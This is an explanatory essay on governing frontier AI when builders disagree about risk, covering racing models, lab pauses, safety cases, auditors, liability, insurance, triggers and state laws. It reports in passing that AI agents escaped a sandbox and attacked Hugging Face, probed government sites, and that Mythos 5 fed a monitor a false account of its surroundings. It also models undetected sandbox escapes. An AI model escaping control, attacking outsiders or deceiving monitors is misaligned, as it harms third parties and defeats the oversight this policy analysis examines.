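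People disagree about how much harm an unsafe technology is likely to do to people who don't use it. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, has argued in an online discussion that an unsafe technology seldom makes the world much worse if its accidents mainly hurt the people who chose to use it. People would stop flying if planes crashed so often that the danger outweighed the value of the trip, so those who keep flying presumably gain more than they lose. Garfinkel says the same of bridges that might collapse, but not of viruses that might escape from a laboratory and infect people who have nothing to do with it.

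Garfinkel also doubts that accidents would keep causing large external harm. The more dangerous a technology is, the less anyone wants to develop or use it, and making it safer is largely an engineering problem that everybody has some reason to solve. An exception would be an early accident so severe that nobody survived to fix the fault.

Another participant replied that competition can outweigh this deterrent, and took an example from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. During the Cold War, American officials deciding how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air weighed the risk of crashes against the military advantage of having the bombers ready. Several crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, though none set off a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governs Greenland, had good reason to want less dangerous flights, but it could not build a safer substitute, and the United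 States ignored Denmark's declared ban on nuclear weapons.

The same participant conceded that the United States did eventually replace the flights with missiles and submarines, as Garfinkel's argument would predict. Garfinkel granted that builders can have reason to use a technology so unsafe that it makes the world worse, but only if each unit brings its users large benefits with little danger to themselves and considerable danger to outsiders, and the technology's safety improves slowly. Garfinkel thinks nuclear weapons meet these conditions unusually well because countries value them so highly and because their purpose is to harm other people. Garfinkel finds it easiest to imagine a permanent disaster from AI systems that resemble such weapons, and much harder to imagine one from ordinary AI products that spread gradually.

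AI agents already meet some of these conditions. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim was an outside company, while OpenAI stood to gain from the training. But the exposed iCloud photos belonged to the person using Muse, and accidents of that sort drive customers away. Huang and Amodei disagree about whether the danger to outsiders is large and whether safety is improving slowly.

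Users can avoid only the dangers they know about. Passengers judge the safety of flying from a long public record of crashes, but customers of an AI agent have no similar record.

### A race between teams that agree about the danger

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a case in which builders cut back on safety even though they agree about the risk and would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone.

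In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every level equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. All the teams know this, so they share one exact model of the risk.

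A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, and suppose that neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with full precautions. If one team lowers *s* by a hundredth, its chance of winning rises by a hundredth divided by μ, or 0.67 of a percentage point. It also accepts an extra 1 per cent chance of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.5 of a point. The cut is worth making, and the other team reasons in the same way. They go on cutting until *s* reaches 0.75. At that level winning is worth only 0.75, so a further cut would gain 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.5 of a point, which is exactly what it would cost. Economists call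 such a resting place a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The general formula is

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.

Two teams that both dread a disaster therefore face a 25 per cent chance of one. The next table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ still at 1.5.

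| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In this model, lower enmity always reduces the danger. So does a higher μ, because a team that can win by skill gains less from skimping on safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

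Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can be harmful. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop some precautions. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores that compare their models with their rivals', which brings the industry closer to the right-hand column of the table. The finding does not count against sharing research on safety, because it concerns knowledge of who is ahead, and the teams in the model already know everything about the danger.

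The model leaves out a good deal by assuming one race with one winner, no minor accidents to learn from, and precautions that always slow development. The Muse launch did not follow that pattern, since Meta waited and then overtook its rivals in the app charts. The model would fit better if some future system gave its owner a lasting lead. Meta's August essay warned about the value of a two-month lead, which suggests that people in the industry take that possibility seriously.

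Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that every team had the same beliefs. If beliefs differed, a team that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions, score higher and win more often. The unilateralist's curse favours optimists in a similar way. Nobody could check the winning team's estimate of the danger until its AI already existed.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. In September, Meta's chief executive rejected the idea of coordination.

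Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints an open letter whose signatories wrote that competition keeps both companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Not everybody accepted the comparison. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Huang also denies that competition prevents the labs from slowing down. According to Dina,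 he told Klein he had never before heard of company heads wanting exemptions from competition and liability rules in order to slow down.

Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff ran smaller ones to gather evidence of alignment. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Fortune reported that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training, and that both companies were partly responding to the letter.

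OpenAI's conduct fits the delay example well. Delay began to look worthwhile when the company raised its estimate of the danger. It had learned that its agents could break out and attack another company, and on 7 August it concluded that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Before that, it had monitored only the training runs and internal uses that it considered riskiest. Nothing suggests that the company came to care more about safety between July and August.

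A second pause followed in September, after agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop by itself, but both came after something had already gone wrong, and the one in August lasted only two weeks. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman was also talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. He would have had little reason to discuss that if he had thought it was enough for OpenAI to pause by itself.

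The pauses and the letter are easier to reconcile if short and long delays have very different costs. Suppose five builders correctly believe that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that any disaster would cost every builder 1,000. The chance of at least one disaster is again 41 per cent. If a pause halves one builder's own risk, the total falls to 38 per cent, which saves that builder about 33 on average. The builder therefore gains by pausing alone for two weeks at a cost of 10, but not by pausing alone for a year, which might cost 100 in lost ground.

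If all five builders paused for the year, the chance of a disaster would fall to 23 per cent, saving each of them 183 at a cost of 100. But once the other four had paused, the fifth would gain only about 41 by joining them, so it would do better to carry on. The builders therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over the long pause but not the short one. Sinofsky and Huang can cite the short pauses as proof that labs are free to stop, and the signatories can still be right that no lab will stop alone for as long as they think the work might take. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

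Beliefs about risk still matter when builders negotiate. A builder who put each company's risk at 0.1 per cent would expect the joint pause to save it 2.5, so it would refuse to give up 100 for the pause, even if it were certain that its rivals would keep their word. This may be close to Meta's reason for refusing, in which case better verification would not change Zuckerberg's mind.

In October Meta released two new models, and Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Forlini argues that his refusal could mean no slowdown at all, because a joint effort is only as strong as its weakest link. That is too pessimistic for the five builders above. If four of them paused and the fifth did not, the chance of a disaster would still fall from 41 to 27 per cent, more than three-quarters of the reduction if all five paused. Each of the four would give up 100 and save about 143. But the fifth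 would draw ahead while they waited, and each month of its lead would increase what they gave up by staying in the pause.

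## How safety rules can work without agreement about the risk

A government could make safety work compulsory even if builders disagree about the risk. In the earlier example, a delay for safety work cost a company 10, and a builder who put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent expected to save only 0.5 by waiting. Suppose a regulator now fines any company 15 for releasing a model without doing the work. Waiting still costs 10, which is less than the fine, so the builder waits. A builder who puts the chance at zero also waits, and neither has to change its mind about the risk.

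The United States licensed reactors for more than 20 years without a usable estimate of the chance of a meltdown, and bridge firms build to a reliability target set by someone else. These examples are a serious objection to the idea that builders need a shared failure model.

The penalty deters a builder only if the builder expects to be caught. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of 15 becomes an expected penalty of 7.5, and a builder who sees no danger will release. To deter that builder, the regulator would have to catch more than two-thirds of violations, or raise the penalty above 20 while still catching half. The builder can judge how often inspectors catch violations without having any opinion about misalignment.

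Deciding what counts as safety work is harder. A builder who sees no danger will choose the cheapest version that satisfies the inspector. If a token review costs 1 and passes, the builder will do that, and the chance of disaster will stay the same. The regulator also has to believe that the work is worth its cost, and one who put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent would have little reason to impose the delay. The rule therefore moves the disagreement from the companies to the regulator. The least worried builder no longer decides for everyone, but if the regulator requires the wrong precaution, every company will take it.

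### Safety cases

A regulator who cannot specify what safety work is needed can require the developer to work it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, so the regulator can stop a system without having to show that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

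Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI uses "safety claim" to mean a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, for example that agents in a certain sandbox cannot reach the internet. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks adequately, and it must state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

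In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, so it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November and required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release.

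Someone still has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the people who want to release a model also judge its safety case, the outcome depends on their beliefs about the risk as much as it would without one.

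Independent reviewers could also disagree. In a hypothetical safety case, tests show that agents escape from a sandbox once in 1,000 runs and that a monitor misses 1 escape in 100. One reviewer assumes that the two safeguards fail independently and calculates that 1 run in 100,000 ends in an undetected escape. Another remembers the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's false account of its surroundings, and thinks that an agent clever enough to escape would fool the monitor half the time. This reviewer calculates a rate of 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times higher, although both accept every test result. To reach the same verdict, they would have to agree on how often the safeguards fail together and on how low the rate of undetected escapes needs to be. A panel like the one that earthquake scientists devised could represent both views fairly, but a regulator would still have to decide what rate is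 acceptable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Huamani reported that outside evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops under Amodei's plan. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. That month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

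OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether a training method rewards deception, according to Constantin. An evaluator can investigate all three without taking a position on the chance of extinction, which may be why Amodei, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang all favour some form of outside assessment. However, Huamani quotes Huang as saying, "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations." Elon Musk would let rival companies examine each new model for a week or two, since they have an incentive to find its faults. Demis Hassabis prefers a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, probably funded by the industry.

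Evaluators are better at establishing what happened than at settling how to interpret it. For example, Huang and Amodei agree that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face but disagree about how worrying the attack was. An evaluator's report can stop a release only if the company or a regulator has agreed beforehand which findings would be bad enough to stop it.

Evaluators also need a reason to be strict. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares auditors whom developers choose and pay with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies competed for business from the companies whose securities they graded. If each of five auditors has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and the developer can try all five, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will pass it. Weil argues that to take away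 lenient auditors' licences, the government would need the same expertise it lacked when it turned to private auditors.

OpenAI's principles also give labs time to fix problems before assessors publish them and let labs request redactions. Both are sensible when a finding could help an attacker, but they give labs some influence over what the public learns.

### Liability and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would rather give the auditor's job to insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. On the AXRP podcast episode *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), host Daniel Filan asked him whether liability can work when people disagree so widely about the danger. Weil conceded that liability alone might not make a company careful if its leaders dismissed the risk, and gave Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as an example. But he said that if the law also required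 insurance, the company would have to convince an insurer.

In the delay example, suppose the law makes the builder insure against the full loss of 1,000, and the insurer puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent without the safety work. Leaving out overheads and profit, the insurer charges 50 for a release without the work and 25 for one with it. A builder who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent will think both premiums are far too high, but can still save 25 on the premium by spending 10 on the safety work.

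Insurers do not need an agreed failure model either, only a price at which they are willing to offer cover. Weil points out that they insured satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and reactors before one had melted down. They charge more when there is little evidence about a risk, so a developer can lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine.

Under ordinary negligence law, though, an injured party can collect only if it identifies a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the harm. Weil told AXRP that this is difficult when nobody knows how to build a safe system. After a bridge collapse, by contrast, lawyers can compare the design with the engineering code. Strict liability, under which even a careful defendant pays, would avoid this problem. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California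 Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work alone, because companies without liability would still not bear the costs they cause.

The result also depends on the insurer's estimate. An insurer that put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would reduce the premium by only 5 in return for the safety work, so the builder would skip the work and release anyway. Weil expects competition to correct such mistakes, since an insurer that charges too little has to pay the claims. But if the true chance is 5 per cent, an insurer that covered ten independent releases would have a 60 per cent chance of paying nothing. Meanwhile, its low prices would attract customers from more cautious insurers.

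Finally, the insurer must be able to pay. If it could pay only 100, the premiums would fall to 5 and 2.5, and the saving would no longer justify the delay. Weil accepts that private insurance can cover only an "insurable layer" of harm. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The federal programme that shares terrorism losses with insurers caps payouts at $100 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of that sum.

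Weil suggests borrowing a rule from nuclear power, under which every reactor operator helps pay for an accident at any plant. The same rule for AI would enlarge the fund for compensation and give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' precautions. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government have insurers estimate the cost of severe AI accidents, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

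Weil would have courts punish near misses to account for possible losses too large for anyone to pay. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part, after which some fall ill. The court would compensate them and add punitive damages for the far worse disaster that the developer had risked. If the developer's practices carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an uninsurable loss of 1 million and a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss, punitive damages of 10,000 for each near miss would make the developer bear the whole expected loss of 1,000. But a jury that put the chance of the larger disaster at 1 in 100,000 would award only 100.

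Filan raised this difficulty, and Weil accepted that disagreement would make the scheme harder to run. But he replied that regulators who write detailed rules need to know even more, because they have to estimate the risk and also decide what developers should do about it. This is a good argument for liability over detailed rules, but it doesn't help with a disaster that happens without a near miss first. Weil acknowledged that such disasters may exist and would need other policies.

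### Triggers set in advance

A company can also promise to act when a measurement reaches a fixed level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's framework has two such levels. A model with "High" capability must have safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

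On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. People with very different forecasts for 2030 could agree on whether a model had done this in a test.

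The two sides would also have to agree that the warning sign that triggers a rule comes before the harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, about seven weeks before the company rated any model Critical. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. Similarly, a rule that closed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in winds above 60 miles per hour would not have helped, because the wind was below that limit when the bridge fell.

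A trigger therefore needs its own safety margin. If models become dangerous at a score of 80 on some hacking test, scores rise by 10 points a month, and evaluators test every three months, the trigger has to be at 50 or lower, because a model just below it at one test could be close to 80 by the next. If progress doubled to 20 points a month, the trigger would have to drop to 20. So the people who set it need to agree on roughly where the danger begins and how fast models are approaching it, and the rate of progress can change without warning.

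*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan for thresholds that all labs would observe. One proposed measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Labs could calculate perplexity without agreeing about the risk, but it is only indirect evidence of what a model might do. The plan leaves the exact threshold open.

### What the law requires in December 2026

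The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models asks developers to model systemic risk with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term and that experts do not agree on which methods qualify. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission could now fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

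Three American states have passed laws governing large frontier AI developers. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
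| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Jackson and colleagues note that California's law, like the European code, largely lets developers choose how to assess risk. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent could use a method that supports this figure, publish a framework with few precautions, follow it and still comply. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework much more easily than whether the framework requires enough precautions.

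New York's fines are also small compared with the cost of a delay. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. In the delay example, the penalty would be well below 10. The European maximum is at least 15 times as large as a share of revenue.

Another gap concerns unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to the Californian and European rules, covers the company's released models but only "in some cases" those it uses internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

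Congress may go further with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, according to Weil. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot programme in which up to five approved organisations would issue certificates that help a developer in court but don't fully protect it. In November, Amodei proposed federal rules on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. He also wants developers who comply with such rules to remain liable for harm, and Mowshowitz agrees. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for the company that frontier laboratories currently "largely set their own rules".

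### Preparing for harm under any forecast

Some precautions are worth taking whichever forecast is right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience the most neglected. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They also want serious institutional reform. For instance, if AI speeds up drug discovery, they would ask how regulators could speed up testing too.

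Narayanan and Kapoor had made a fuller case for resilience in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that estimates of AI risk are based on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so governments should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers to use AI in defence. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is better able to withstand a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal or an escaped AI agent.

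People who agree on such measures may still disagree about how much to spend. If one set of backup systems costs 10 and prevents 12 in losses from ordinary cyberattacks, everybody has reason to buy it. A second set that costs 10 and prevents 2 in ordinary losses makes sense only to someone who expects a much worse attack. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks, so some places may lack even the first set.

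Other forms of resilience reopen the original dispute about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open model releases, but acknowledge that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Resilience also depends on people being able to recover after a failure, so it suits the accidents that Huang expects and many of those that Amodei expects, but not a permanent loss of control.

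### Who decides what is safe enough

Safety cases, audits and triggers all need a limit on acceptable risk, and the companies have set many of these themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West object to this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that the expert's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Norman Rasmussen's team took the same view when it declined to say how much reactor risk was acceptable.

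Khlaaf and Myers West, writing in 2025 mainly about military AI, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism". By this they mean that companies apply safety engineers' terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", to weaker procedures, and so appear to meet standards they have not met. They also think companies use speculative talk of extinction and an arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. A common threshold that developers negotiated among themselves could be less strict than the standards that already protect the public.

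This criticism is strongest where AI is added to a system that already has a safety standard. A model that helps to fly an aircraft should meet the rules for flight software, and a new AI threshold would be a poor reason to relax them. OpenAI's admission that its safety cases cannot yet match those in aviation supports this point, though it also shows that the company is open about the difference. For an AI system that escapes its developer's control, no comparable standard exists to weaken, so someone has to write the first one.

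Choosing a limit democratically would not settle the dispute about probability. Starr suggested that nuclear power should expose a person to no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years is about 1 per cent per year, roughly 100 times Starr's limit. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent, if it covered the same ten years, would be below 1 in 100,000 per year, less than a tenth of the limit. A legislature that applied Starr's limit to AI would have to stop the industry if it accepted Hubinger's estimate, but could let it continue if it accepted LeCun's.
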